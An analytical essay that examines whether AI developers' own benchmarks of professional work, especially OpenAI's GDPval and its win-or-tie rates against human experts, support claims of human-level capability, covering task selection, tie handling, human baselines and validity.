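# Can AI agents' human-level scores on developers' own tests of real-world work be trusted as evidence of capability?

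## What is being claimed when an AI agent is said to match human professionals?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. Companies that build agents test them on samples of professional work, and since 2025 they have published scores showing some agents matching or beating people who do such work for a living. In the best-known cases, the company that built the agent also designed the test, ran it and announced the result.

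On 17 July 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, claimed in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that its new agent's output on an internal benchmark of complex knowledge work was comparable to or better than that of humans in roughly half the cases. OpenAI said that experts judged the outputs and that the human work came from top performers in each field. It gave three examples of tasks: a competitive analysis of on-demand urgent care providers, detailed amortization schedules, and a search for viable water wells for a green hydrogen plant. It did not say how many tasks there were, how often the judges agreed with one another, or whether they knew which work was the agent's. It published neither the tasks nor the outputs.

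Without the number of tasks, readers can't tell how precise "roughly half" is. Suppose the experts judged 20 tasks, and the agent did as well as the human or better on 10. Its true rate on tasks of that sort could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. With 200 tasks and the same success rate, the range shrinks to about 43% to 57%. These are ordinary 95% intervals, and they assume that the tasks are a random sample, which is a generous assumption for a hand-built test.

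A deliverable is the finished work product that a task calls for, such as a spreadsheet, a legal brief or a slide deck. In a pairwise comparison, a judge looks at two deliverables for the same task, one from the agent and one from a person, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The win-or-tie rate is the share of these comparisons in which the judge picks the agent's deliverable or declares a tie. OpenAI's phrase "comparable to or better than" describes this rate.

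The last term, scaffold or harness, means the software around a model that gives it tools, files, memory and instructions. ChatGPT agent's scaffold included a virtual computer with two kinds of browser and a command line. Scaffolds can change a score substantially. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT‑6 Astra, an OpenAI model of September 2026, reached 99.9% on a test built from unfamiliar puzzle environments with one scaffold and 62.7% with a neutral one. A score therefore reflects the model and scaffold together, even when the headline names only the model.

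### The headline GDPval scores

Ten weeks after the ChatGPT agent launch, OpenAI published GDPval, a test very similar in design to its July benchmark. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced it as a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which experienced professionals wrote based on their own work. OpenAI released 220 of them publicly as the "gold subset". The announcement does not mention the July benchmark, so it is unclear whether the two share any tasks.

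The accompanying paper, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), reported that the best model tested came from a competitor, Anthropic. That model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons on the gold subset. The paper's next sentence gives the result as "just over half the tasks", which does not match this figure, but the launch announcement correctly has "just under half". OpenAI continued the series with three more announcements: *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025); *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, which The Next Web (2026) covered on 5 March 2026; and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

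| Reported | Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025, OpenAI | GPT‑5 (for comparison) | 38.8% |
| | GPT‑5.2 Thinking | 70.9% |
| | GPT‑5.2 Pro | 74.1% |
| March 2026, OpenAI | GPT‑5.3‑Codex | 70.9% |
| | GPT‑5.4 | 83.0% |
| | GPT‑5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| April 2026, OpenAI | GPT‑5.5 | 84.9% |
| | GPT‑5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
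| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The jump OpenAI emphasized most came in December 2025, when it called GPT‑5.2 Thinking its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". An appendix to the same announcement splits the model's 70.9% rate of beating or tying professionals into its parts. Judges clearly preferred the model's work in 49.8% of comparisons and rated it a tie in about 21%. For GPT‑5, clear wins were 35.5% and ties only about 3%. About 14 points of the 32-point rise between the two models therefore came from clear wins and about 18 from ties. That is still real progress, since a tie with a professional is better than a loss, but the combined rate doesn't show how much of the gain came from ties.

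The later rows are somewhat harder to interpret than the earlier ones. OpenAI said that expert human judges made the comparisons for GPT‑5.2, but did not say in its GPT‑5.5 announcement who or what judged. It also ran GPT‑5.4 at a higher reasoning effort (a setting for how much computation the model spends before it answers) than GPT‑5.2. These differences don't cast doubt on the upward trend, but small gaps such as the 1.9 points between GPT‑5.4 and GPT‑5.5 deserve little weight.

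OpenAI's latest published win-or-tie rate for GDPval appears to be the 84.9% of April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, instead reports results on GDPval‑AA v2, a variant scored in Elo points, which rate contestants relative to one another. GPT‑5.6 Sol has 1,747.8 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 1,759.6, but the table includes no human. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses an internal "GDPval v2" built from longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates that launch to 17 November 2026. OpenAI highlighted a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT‑6 Astra, but that gain alone doesn't show whether the new model matches human professionals.

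### Outside professions and the developer's own work

GDPval belongs to a larger group of internal evaluations, meaning tests that a developer designs or runs itself and whose tasks, outputs or grades are at least partly unpublished. Most of those that concern professional work imitate jobs outside the developer's own company. OpenAI, for example, tests its models on the spreadsheet work of junior investment bankers, such as building a model of a leveraged buyout, and has reported scores rising from 59.1% for GPT‑5.1 to 88.5% for GPT‑5.5. When OpenAI introduced the test, it explained that each task has hundreds of criteria for correctness and the use of formulas. A model's score is its average against such criteria, whereas GDPval compares the model's work with a human's. The 88.5% therefore does not mean that GPT‑5.5 beat or tied a banker 88.5% of the time, and without knowing what a junior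 banker would score, nobody can say whether it is above or below the human level.

Developers base other internal evaluations on their own work. For GPT‑5.6, OpenAI described a suite based on real AI research tasks: debugging research systems, speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips, running machine-learning experiments, and improving another model. GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 68.3% on the debugging part, compared with 50.0% for GPT‑5.5.

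The kind of work a test imitates affects the evidence it provides. When OpenAI tests a model on nursing or accountancy, it relies on hired experts to know what good work looks like, but any nurse or accountant can read a published task and say whether it resembles the job. OpenAI's researchers can judge research on the company's own systems without outside help, but hardly anyone outside the company can check their judgments because the systems and the past problems are private.

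### From a score to a claim about work

In the GPT‑5.2 announcement, OpenAI makes four increasingly broad claims within a few paragraphs. The first is that judges preferred the model's deliverable or called a tie in 70.9% of comparisons. The second is that the model "outperforms industry professionals" at well-specified knowledge work in 44 occupations, and the third is that it performs at or above a human expert level. The fourth, which OpenAI words more cautiously than the third, is that the model can help with professional work under human oversight, because it produced its outputs at more than 11 times the speed and under 1% of the cost. Only the first claim is an observation; the others are inferences, and each needs support that the one before it does not provide.

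The gold subset has five tasks for accountants and auditors. An agent's deliverables might beat the human ones on all five. We could conclude that it would also win on other accounting tasks of that kind only if the five are a fair sample, the judges' preferences reflect the quality of the work, and the agent was not trained on the tasks or their answers.

Anyone who concludes that the agent has the general capability of an expert accountant must also assume that skill at tasks with a complete written brief carries over to tasks without one. OpenAI's own researchers give reason for caution about that assumption. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people, and they found that models did worse when the brief gave them less context. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) also narrowed their opening description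 of the test in the 2026 ICLR conference version of *GDPval*, from "economically valuable tasks" to "economically valuable knowledge-work tasks".

Deployment means using the agent for real work, with real clients and consequences. The results depend on things that can't be seen in any deliverable, such as who checks the figures, how long the checking takes and how much harm an unnoticed error does. When OpenAI launched GDPval, it acknowledged that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down.

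So people infer performance on similar tasks from the score, general capability from that performance, and results in deployment from that capability. A later inference can fail even if the earlier ones hold. For example, a GDPval score can be sound even if a firm that buys the agent sees no benefit. Much of the argument over these tests seems to come from people defending one inference while their opponents attack another.

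Educational testing has long studied this problem under the name of validity. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American professional associations, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. It therefore rejects the common practice of calling a test itself valid. A written driving exam, for example, can be good evidence that someone knows the traffic rules but poor evidence that they can park. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure in which evaluators spell out the inferences that lead from the score to the conclusion, then look for evidence on each, especially the doubtful ones.

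*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. One of its examples is a model with a high score on a mathematics benchmark. The score may show that the model can solve the kinds of problems found in mathematics tests, or that it can reason more broadly, but the broader claim needs evidence beyond the score. Similarly, whether GDPval is a valid test depends on the claim its scores are used to support. A score of 84.9% could be used to claim that GPT‑5.5 writes deliverables as good as a professional's from a full brief, or that it could do the professional's job, and whether the score is good evidence may well differ between the two claims.

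### Capability and reliable performance

"Can do the work" is ambiguous. Researchers who test AI models tend to say a system has a capability if it can do something under some workable set-up, even if it doesn't succeed every time. Employers mostly want reliable performance, which means succeeding on an ordinary attempt as well as on the best of many.

An agent's chance of succeeding on a single attempt can be far lower than its chance of succeeding at least once in many. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a pass-or-fail task on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96. In a footnote to the ChatGPT agent launch, OpenAI defines a measure of this kind, "oracle@64", as the average across tasks of the agent's best score in 64 runs, with the best run picked using the true grades. People using an agent at work don't have those grades. OpenAI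 presents the measure as an indication of the model's upper-bound potential and of how much consistency it still lacks.

At the strict end, a tester can count only the tasks that an agent gets right on every attempt. On AA‑AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT‑6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures that IBTimes UK reported. If all the questions were equally hard for the model, it would average about 91% on a single attempt, because 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62. Because questions differ in difficulty, the single-attempt average lies between 62.5% and 91%.

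A win-or-tie rate mixes the two ideas. An average near 50% could come from an agent that always wins on half the tasks and always loses on the other half, or from one that wins half the time on every task. A business could give the first agent the tasks that suit it and let it work unsupervised, but it would have to check everything the second one produced.

The distinction also explains why an agent's success is stronger evidence than its failure. If an agent completes a hard task without having seen the answer or tricked the grader, then it can do that task, at least under those conditions. If it fails, the cause may be a missing tool, a bad instruction or too little time to think. OpenAI first reported a score of 64.7% for GPT‑5.3‑Codex on OSWorld‑Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer through screenshots. It later raised the figure to 74.0%, explaining in its GPT‑5.4 announcement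 that a new setting had let the model see the images at their original resolution. The earlier score had understated what the model could do by about nine points.

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found stray black squares in more than half of the PDF files that GPT‑5 produced. A prompt telling the model to check its work and inspect the rendered pages eliminated them. The judges who had marked those files down were right to do so, but it would have been a mistake to infer that GPT‑5 couldn't make a clean PDF.

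This asymmetry has limits, which matter particularly for tests of professional work. A set-up can help so much that part of the success belongs to whoever built it, for example when an expert has broken the task into steps and written instructions for each one. Success in a pairwise comparison is also a judge's preference, which is less objective than whether a program runs or a proof checks. A single win over a professional may reflect an unusually weak human deliverable or an unusually lenient judge, so a claim of capability requires many comparisons and depends on what the judges were looking at.

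## How are the tasks chosen and written?

The win-or-tie rates reported so far are averages over a set of tasks, and a different set could have given a different average. OpenAI has explained how it built GDPval's set in far more detail than it has for its other internal tests. Patwardhan and colleagues give the fullest account in the 2026 conference version of their paper, which adds explanations and tables to the 2025 version. The two versions agree on nearly all the figures about the test's construction, but they give different sources for an important input, the hours used to calculate each task's dollar value.

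### From GDP to 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%). Together these sectors make up about 76% of GDP. Within each sector, the researchers took the five occupations with the highest total wages, provided the work was predominantly digital. Retail has only four, so the total is 44. The 2026 version adds that they stopped there because of the budget for collecting data.

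The researchers used O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, to decide which occupations were digital. O*NET lists the tasks in each job and rates how relevant, important and frequent they are. The researchers had GPT‑4o, an older OpenAI model, label every task as "primarily manual/physical" or "primarily digital/knowledge work". An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the job, weighted by the O*NET ratings. OpenAI called the 60% threshold a starting point for the first version of the test.

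Patwardhan and colleagues published the full calculation for counter and rental clerks, an occupation that qualified for the test with a digital share of 63.9%. GPT‑4o labelled advising customers on the use and care of merchandise as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as physical. The difference is hard to see, since both are conversations across a counter. Had GPT‑4o labelled the advice as physical too, the share would have fallen to 57.3% and the occupation would not have qualified.

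Few occupations are that close to the threshold. The researchers also compared their digital shares with an established framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, and found that the shares rise with analytical and interpersonal work and fall with manual work. So the method probably separates office jobs from factory jobs well enough. The meaning of "digital" is a more serious problem. Registered nurses score 81% and social workers 92%, which makes sense only if "digital" means something like "not manual". Nursing therefore qualified based on the whole job, including conversations with patients, but the tasks nurses wrote for GDPval cover only work that ends in a computer file.

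GDPval also counts each occupation equally rather than weighting it by its contribution to GDP. In the United States, general and operations managers earn a total of about $477 billion a year and concierges about $1.8 billion, but each occupation has five tasks in the gold subset and so determines 2.3% of the score. The real estate and information occupations together account for about 3% of the wages that GDPval covers but 23% of the tasks.

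This matters because models' performance varies by sector. In the original results, the strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate. A wage-weighted score could therefore be higher or lower than the published one.

The limit of five occupations per sector also leaves out a lot of office work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, adds 83 tasks in 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The median new task comes with six reference files, compared with one in GDPval. The new tasks aren't weighted by GDP either.

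### Writing and reviewing a task

OpenAI recruited professionals to write tasks for their own occupations, with at least five for each occupation. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable made by a professional, which is compared with the AI's.

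Patwardhan and colleagues describe each GDPval task as based on an actual work product, though OpenAI's launch announcement also includes deliverables that are "similarly constructed". The writers had instructions to leave out personal and confidential information, and they replaced any that reviewers found with realistic fictional data, so a task is best understood as an edited version of work a professional once did.

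OpenAI's models first screened each submission for obvious faults, such as a missing file, work not done on a computer, or a task that looked like five minutes' work. Writers could override this screening. A general reviewer then checked the task against the project's requirements, a reviewer from the same occupation judged how typical it was, and another expert worked with the writer until it met the standard. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. Most reviewers were task writers whom OpenAI had promoted.

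The reviewer from the occupation also had to confirm that another member of the profession could complete the task with the context provided. Without a rule like this, the right answer could depend on something neither the model nor the judges could know, such as what a particular client said months earlier, and the comparison would be meaningless. But the rule also excludes a lot of professional work, because that work depends on this kind of knowledge.

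### One task, from request to deliverable

Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster shows one example, a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The concierge team manages reservations for the "hale club", a secondary membership that lets new or prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The task is to write a standard operating procedure, as a PDF, that shows the team how to enter these reservations.

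The request comes with two Word files, one with the steps for making a reservation and the other with screenshots to illustrate them. It also specifies who will read the document, which should be easy to follow, professionally branded, and suitable for both print and screen. The model writes the procedure, places the screenshots and exports a PDF. A judge then compares this PDF with the one made by a human.

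A concierge who had to produce the same document at work, without the two files, would probably have to:

1. notice that colleagues are entering reservations inconsistently, and decide that a written procedure would help;
2. log in to the club's reservation software and work out the right sequence of steps, most likely by asking whoever knows it best;
3. take the screenshots, keeping members' names and details out of them;
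4. ask a manager about awkward cases, such as a prospect who abandons a house purchase halfway through a stay;
5. write the document and lay it out;
6. have a colleague try to follow it, fix whatever confuses them, and get it approved;
7. update it when the software changes.

The GDPval task consists of writing the document and laying it out. Someone else has already decided that the team needs a procedure, found out the steps and taken the screenshots, and no concierge tests the finished document by using it to make a reservation. This is still real work, since managers do give junior colleagues notes and screenshots and ask for a clean document, and a model that does it well saves someone an afternoon. But a judge who prefers the model's PDF learns nothing about whether the model could have found out the steps itself.

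### What the requests leave out

The concierge example leaves out most of the job's context because of restrictions that apply to the whole test. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical work and tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication. These exclusions affect some occupations much more than others. They remove fairly little of the work of an editor who marks up manuscripts, but a sales manager or a social worker may spend most of the week talking to people.

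The format also removes the work of finding out what the task is. A GDPval request names the deliverable, and the model gets one attempt, with no chance to ask questions or get feedback. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. It adds that the test doesn't cover revising the brief after the client comments on it.

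Patwardhan and colleagues had experts from the occupations rate the instructions. The experts found 89% of the gold subset well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real life, and under 3% overspecified. This is evidence against the suspicion that the requests are unnaturally complete. But I think the requests could be normal for work handed over in writing and still not represent the whole profession, since only part of its work is handed over that way.

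To test how much the context helps, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length by cutting directions to particular data in the reference files, advice on how to approach the problem, and detailed formatting expectations. Human experts judged that GPT‑5 did worse on the shortened requests, and it struggled in particular to work out the missing context. This test used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates aren't comparable with the published ones.

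The experiment shows that part of GPT‑5's score depended on information in the request that a professional might have had to find. The researchers report no human work done from the shortened requests, so we can't tell whether professionals would have coped better. An accountant who had never seen the client's files might also do worse without directions. In most offices, the relevant comparison is with an employee who has been there for years and doesn't need the directions, but GDPval doesn't make that comparison. Newer tests that make agents search for their own context address part of this problem.

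A model's overall win rate also depends on what share of the test's tasks are short. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks that take a professional up to two hours, and that win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Suppose a model wins or ties 60% of comparisons on short tasks and 40% on long ones. It would score 50% if half the tasks were short and 55% if three-quarters were.

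This finding comes from 2025 models, and later models may well show a flatter decline. Task length may also be a proxy for other factors, such as the number of files or the occupation. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful about extending a GDPval score to projects that take weeks, because OpenAI estimates that half of the gold subset's tasks take five hours or less.

### What a task is worth

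Each task's dollar value is the estimated number of hours it takes multiplied by the median hourly wage in the occupation. The values in the gold subset run from about $13 to $4,114, with a median of $175 and a mean of $398.

The wages come from government statistics, but the hours are less certain. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote in their 2025 text that they used the average estimated completion time, but in the 2026 version they wrote that they used the estimate of the expert who wrote the task. Reviewers checked the writers' estimates, but the paper gives an average of 9.49 hours in a summary table and 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, in its cost analysis for the same 220 tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* gives a median of 2.34 hours for GDPval, less than half of OpenAI's median of five hours. If the lower estimate is right, the typical task is worth roughly half as much as OpenAI calculated.

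The method also values a task by the cost of the professional's time, which can be very different from what the work is worth to the person who needs it. An hour spent spotting an error in a contract could save a client millions, but GDPval would value it at a lawyer's hourly wage. These dollar values don't affect the win-or-tie rate, which counts a $13 task and a $4,114 task equally, but they matter when someone multiplies a win rate by a wage bill to estimate how much work AI could take over.

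### How much of the work do the tasks cover?

Patwardhan and colleagues say in their abstract that GDPval covers the majority of O*NET work activities for its 44 occupations. A work activity is a very broad category, such as analysing information or thinking creatively, and O*NET has only 41 of them. Its list of tasks is much finer. Explaining rental fees to a customer is one task and keeping records of rented items is another. An appendix shows how much of each list the gold subset touches:

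| Unit counted | Number in O*NET, as the paper gives it | Touched by the gold subset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71.4% |
| Work activities | 41 | 26 | 63.4% |
| Tasks | 1,470 | 208 | 14.15% |

All three percentages describe the same 220 GDPval tasks. The tasks cover a high share of work activities because the categories are so broad that almost any office document falls under several. An accountant's spreadsheet and a social worker's report both involve analysing information, so either is enough to cover that activity.

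The 1,470 tasks can't be the whole O*NET catalogue, although the table's label suggests they are. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares how people and agents do the same tasks, reports that O*NET has 18,796 task requirements across 923 occupations. The 1,470 are presumably the tasks of GDPval's 44 occupations, or about 33 per occupation. The gold subset covers 208 of them, which is between four and five per occupation on average and about 1.1% of the full catalogue.

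Some of the 1,470 tasks are physical, and GDPval was never meant to include those. Leaving them out would raise the coverage only from 14% to roughly 16%, because the 44 occupations are on average about 89% digital by OpenAI's own scoring. The full set has six times as many tasks as the gold subset and probably covers more, but Patwardhan and colleagues give coverage figures only for the gold subset, which is also where their win rates come from.

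Other researchers have obtained high coverage from a small number of tasks by sampling broad skills. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* groups O*NET tasks by the skills they share, designs a few representative tasks for each skill, and on that basis claims to cover 71.9% of the daily tasks involved. This is a reasonable way to save money on a study, but it assumes that an agent that analyses data well in one occupation will do so in another, which is one of the things a test across many occupations should check.

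GDPval has a stronger claim to being representative when its tasks are judged one at a time. Experts rated the tasks in the gold subset 4.5 out of 5 on average for how representative they were of the occupation, and I see no reason to doubt that most of them would look familiar to someone in the job. But five typical tasks can still be a poor sample of the job. For example, all five nursing tasks could be typical of a nurse's paperwork, and we would still learn very little from them about the rest of the shift.

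Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals write tasks from their own experience, and the tasks were matched to O*NET afterwards. A fair sample would require drawing tasks at random from something like a record of how nurses spend their hours. Matching tasks to O*NET also takes judgment. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), which maps 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto 1,016 occupations, points out that benchmark tasks often don't spell out the activities needed to complete them.

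GDPval has the advantage of covering more kinds of work than tests limited to programming. But a win-or-tie rate of 70.9% applies only to its 220 tasks, which experts considered typical and an outsider could complete from the files provided. It doesn't measure the share of all professional work that a model does as well as a person.

### A narrower test: investment banking

OpenAI's investment-banking benchmark covers a narrow range of work in depth. OpenAI mentions leveraged buyouts, which are purchases of companies mostly with borrowed money, and three-statement models, which link a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow. GPT‑5.1 scored 59.1% and GPT‑5.2 Thinking 68.4%. OpenAI calls this an increase of 9.3%, but it is 9.3 percentage points, or about 16% in relative terms. GPT‑5.2 Pro scored 71.7%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel* also reports scores for an older model, GPT‑5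 (43.7%), and a newer one, GPT‑5.4 Thinking (87.3%).

A narrow test of this kind avoids several of GDPval's difficulties. The claim is only about financial models in spreadsheets, so it doesn't depend on five tasks representing a whole profession. Correctness is also easier to judge than in a concierge's manual, because graders can check whether a balance sheet balances. OpenAI's hundreds of criteria per task can catch a wrong formula that a judge comparing two well-presented spreadsheets might miss.

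However, OpenAI has published neither the tasks nor their number, and a high average score on a list of criteria doesn't mean the work is finished. If a task had 200 equally weighted criteria, an AI that scored 87.3% would miss about 25 of them, and a single wrong assumption about debt can make a financial model of a buyout useless. This may partly explain the results of a separate test, covered in The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. The bankers considered no output from GPT‑5.4 or its competitors fit to send to a client, although more than half would have used the work as a starting point.

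## Who is the human in the comparison?

"Human level" can mean the level of an average adult, an ordinary member of a profession or one of its best practitioners. An AI can be above one of these and below another. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing the general abilities of AI and humans, recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That makes sense for abilities such as memory or reasoning, but it would set a very low standard for an accounting task, because most adults have never done an accountant's work.

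*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design research experiments, sets a much higher standard. Its human participants were 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two of them then attempted each task under the same limits on time and computing power. They could use an AI model to write code, but not to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt became the standard for the task.

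Taking the best attempt makes the standard harder to reach. Suppose another equally good researcher tries the same task, and ties are impossible. The newcomer would beat a single colleague half the time but the better of two only a third of the time, since each of the three is equally likely to come first. An AI could therefore be as good as these experts and still lose most of its comparisons under the *TasteVal* rule. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of video post-production, instead has three editors do each selected task and takes their median score, which an equally good fourth editor would beat half the time.

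### The professionals OpenAI hired

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that GDPval uses one professional's work per task and that judges see it next to the model's, without labels. Besides years of experience, OpenAI looked for professionals with a record of promotion and management responsibility. It recruited through LinkedIn and direct approaches, and screened applicants with an AI-assisted interview. Most of the people it hired were in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

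In its GPT‑5.2 announcement, OpenAI calls these people "top industry professionals". They are probably better than average for their occupations, but OpenAI reports no comparison with their colleagues, so they could be in the top tenth or only the top half. OpenAI disclosed even less about the "top performers" in its July 2025 benchmark for ChatGPT agent. It didn't explain how it identified them, how many there were, or how much time they had.

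The person who wrote a GDPval task apparently also supplied the human deliverable, which gives the human some advantages over the model. The writer knows exactly what the request means, and reviewers could ask for revisions before accepting the task. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, the writers also attended live training on grading standards, common errors and the expected quality of deliverables. A colleague of the writer seeing the request for the first time would have none of this help and might well produce something worse.

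The way OpenAI paid people could also have lowered the quality of their work. It paid at least $40 an hour and occasionally offered bonuses to increase throughput, subject to quality checks. These bonuses reward finishing more tasks, whereas someone working for an important client has reasons to keep polishing. But OpenAI's staff looked out for low-effort submissions, and pay didn't depend on whether the model won. It is hard to say whether this offset the incentive to work faster.

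Patwardhan and colleagues don't say whether the professionals could use AI. They compare the costs of using a model with those of "unaided experts", which suggests they assumed the professionals worked without it. If some professionals did use ChatGPT, the model's work was partly being compared with other AI work. If none did, the comparison becomes less relevant to employers as more of their staff use AI. OpenAI has presumably kept the same human deliverables since 2025, so its newest scores would compare 2026 models with work professionals did a year or more earlier.

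### What score would mean parity?

Many readers will assume that a win-or-tie rate of 50% means the model is as good as the professional. That is true only if there are no ties. Suppose two equally good experts tie in a share *t* of comparisons. They split the remaining 1 − *t* evenly, so each wins (1 − *t*)/2. Adding the ties gives each expert a win-or-tie rate of

*t* + (1 − *t*)/2 = (1 + *t*)/2.

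When 20% of comparisons are ties, two equally matched experts each score 60%, because the rate counts every tie for both of them.

Another method counts a tie as half a win, so parity is 50% however many ties there are. The table shows both methods applied to the split between wins and ties that OpenAI published with GPT‑5.2. The last three columns are calculated from that split.

| Model | Clear wins | Win-or-tie rate | Ties | Win-or-tie rate at parity | Score with ties as half |
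|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5 | 35.5% | 38.8% | 3.3% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| GPT‑5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 70.9% | 21.1% | 60.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT‑5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 74.1% | 14.1% | 57.1% | 67.1% |

GPT‑5.2 Thinking was about 10 points above parity, not the 21 points you get by subtracting 50 from 70.9. OpenAI's claim of human-level performance still holds after this correction, at least against these human deliverables. But the improvement over GPT‑5 falls from 32 points to 23, because ties became more frequent and raised the win-or-tie rate needed for parity. The gap between the Thinking and Pro versions grows from about 3 points to almost 7.

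OpenAI also lists "no ties" scores of 37.1%, 61.0% and 67.6% for the three models, but doesn't define the term. If it had excluded the ties, the scores would be about 36.7%, 63.1% and 69.8%. The published figures are much closer to the scores that count a tie as half a win, so perhaps the judges had to pick a winner even when they thought the two deliverables were equally good.

The formula also applies to scores published without a split between wins and ties. Parity can never be below 50%, so Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% in the original GDPval results was below parity however many comparisons were ties. The "roughly half" that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT agent was probably below parity too. If a fifth of those comparisons were ties, the agent won about 30% and lost about 50%. GPT‑5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it was above parity unless about 70% or more of them were ties.

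The win-or-tie rate is still worth publishing because it shows how often the model's work was at least as good as the human's. A manager who can get equally good work at a small fraction of the price may not care whether the model's version is better. But a rate of 50% shouldn't be read as human-level performance.

A model at parity with the human may still produce unusable work, because the human deliverable could also be poor. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis does not account for this. A model can also lose and still produce something useful. When OpenAI had other experts rate the severity of GPT‑5's losses, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test based on freelance projects, evaluators also look at the human deliverable, but they decide whether the AI's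 work would be accepted in a realistic freelance setting, which is closer to what a client wants to know.

### The missing control

The parity formula assumes that the two experts are interchangeable, but a task's author and a colleague who sees it for the first time may not be. OpenAI could measure how much this matters by giving the same request and files to a second professional and having judges compare that deliverable with the author's, using the same blind procedure as for the models.

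Suppose second experts scored 40% against the original deliverables, counting ties as half, because the experts who produced those deliverables had substantial advantages. GPT‑5.2 Thinking's 60.4% would then be even more impressive than it looks, because an ordinary qualified colleague would do far worse against the same deliverables. If second experts instead scored 60% because many of the original deliverables were rushed, GPT‑5.2 Thinking would only be about as good as a colleague making a fresh attempt. The published scores don't distinguish these two cases.

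The control would also show how much professionals differ from one another. Two professionals may reasonably include different things in a report, and judges may prefer one version for reasons that have little to do with skill. Without comparisons between humans, we can't tell how much such preferences affect a model's record. Disagreement between judges makes this even harder.

No published test of professional work appears to include this control in full. *AgenticVBench* comes closest. Its three editors worked independently from the same materials as the agents, in a normal editing environment, and were generally not allowed to use agentic AI. The same rubric and grading software scored both the human and the AI videos. The human score therefore comes from fresh workers rather than from an assumption that the human result is perfect. However, the editors did only a subset of the 100 tasks,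 and judges didn't compare their videos blind against one another. *TasteVal* also has at least two people attempt each task, but uses their attempts to set a high standard.

Others who rerun GDPval tend to reuse its original human work. *RRSI* (2026), which studies how to automatically improve the software around a model, has three AI judges choose between an agent's deliverable and the human one on 185 GDPval tasks. It takes a win rate above 50% to mean that the judges prefer the agent's work more often than the expert's. That is correct for a forced choice, but the expert for each task is still the one person whose deliverable came with the benchmark.

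Because those deliverables are available, an outside group could run the control without OpenAI. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the human work cost an average of $361 per task and one expert review cost $86, both at median wages. At those rates, a second deliverable for all 220 tasks would cost about $79,000, and three judgments of each would add about $57,000. Recruitment and the higher pay of experienced professionals would raise the total, but even a sample of 50 tasks would be informative.

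### Hours that nobody timed

GDPval's completion times are estimates by the experts who wrote the tasks. Reviewers checked these estimates, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could still be too high or too low. Review times are more reliable because they come from monitoring software, which recorded an average of 109 minutes for an expert's first look at a task.

The time estimates may also include work that the task doesn't require. A professional who remembers spending seven hours on a report may be counting the time it took to find the data, wait for a colleague's reply and work out what the client wanted. Much of that work is already done in a GDPval task, so a second professional who received the request and all the files might need only three or four hours. Reviewers who relied on their own experience of the job could easily make the same mistake as the task's writer.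 The estimates could also be too low, since experts often forget how long routine work takes them.

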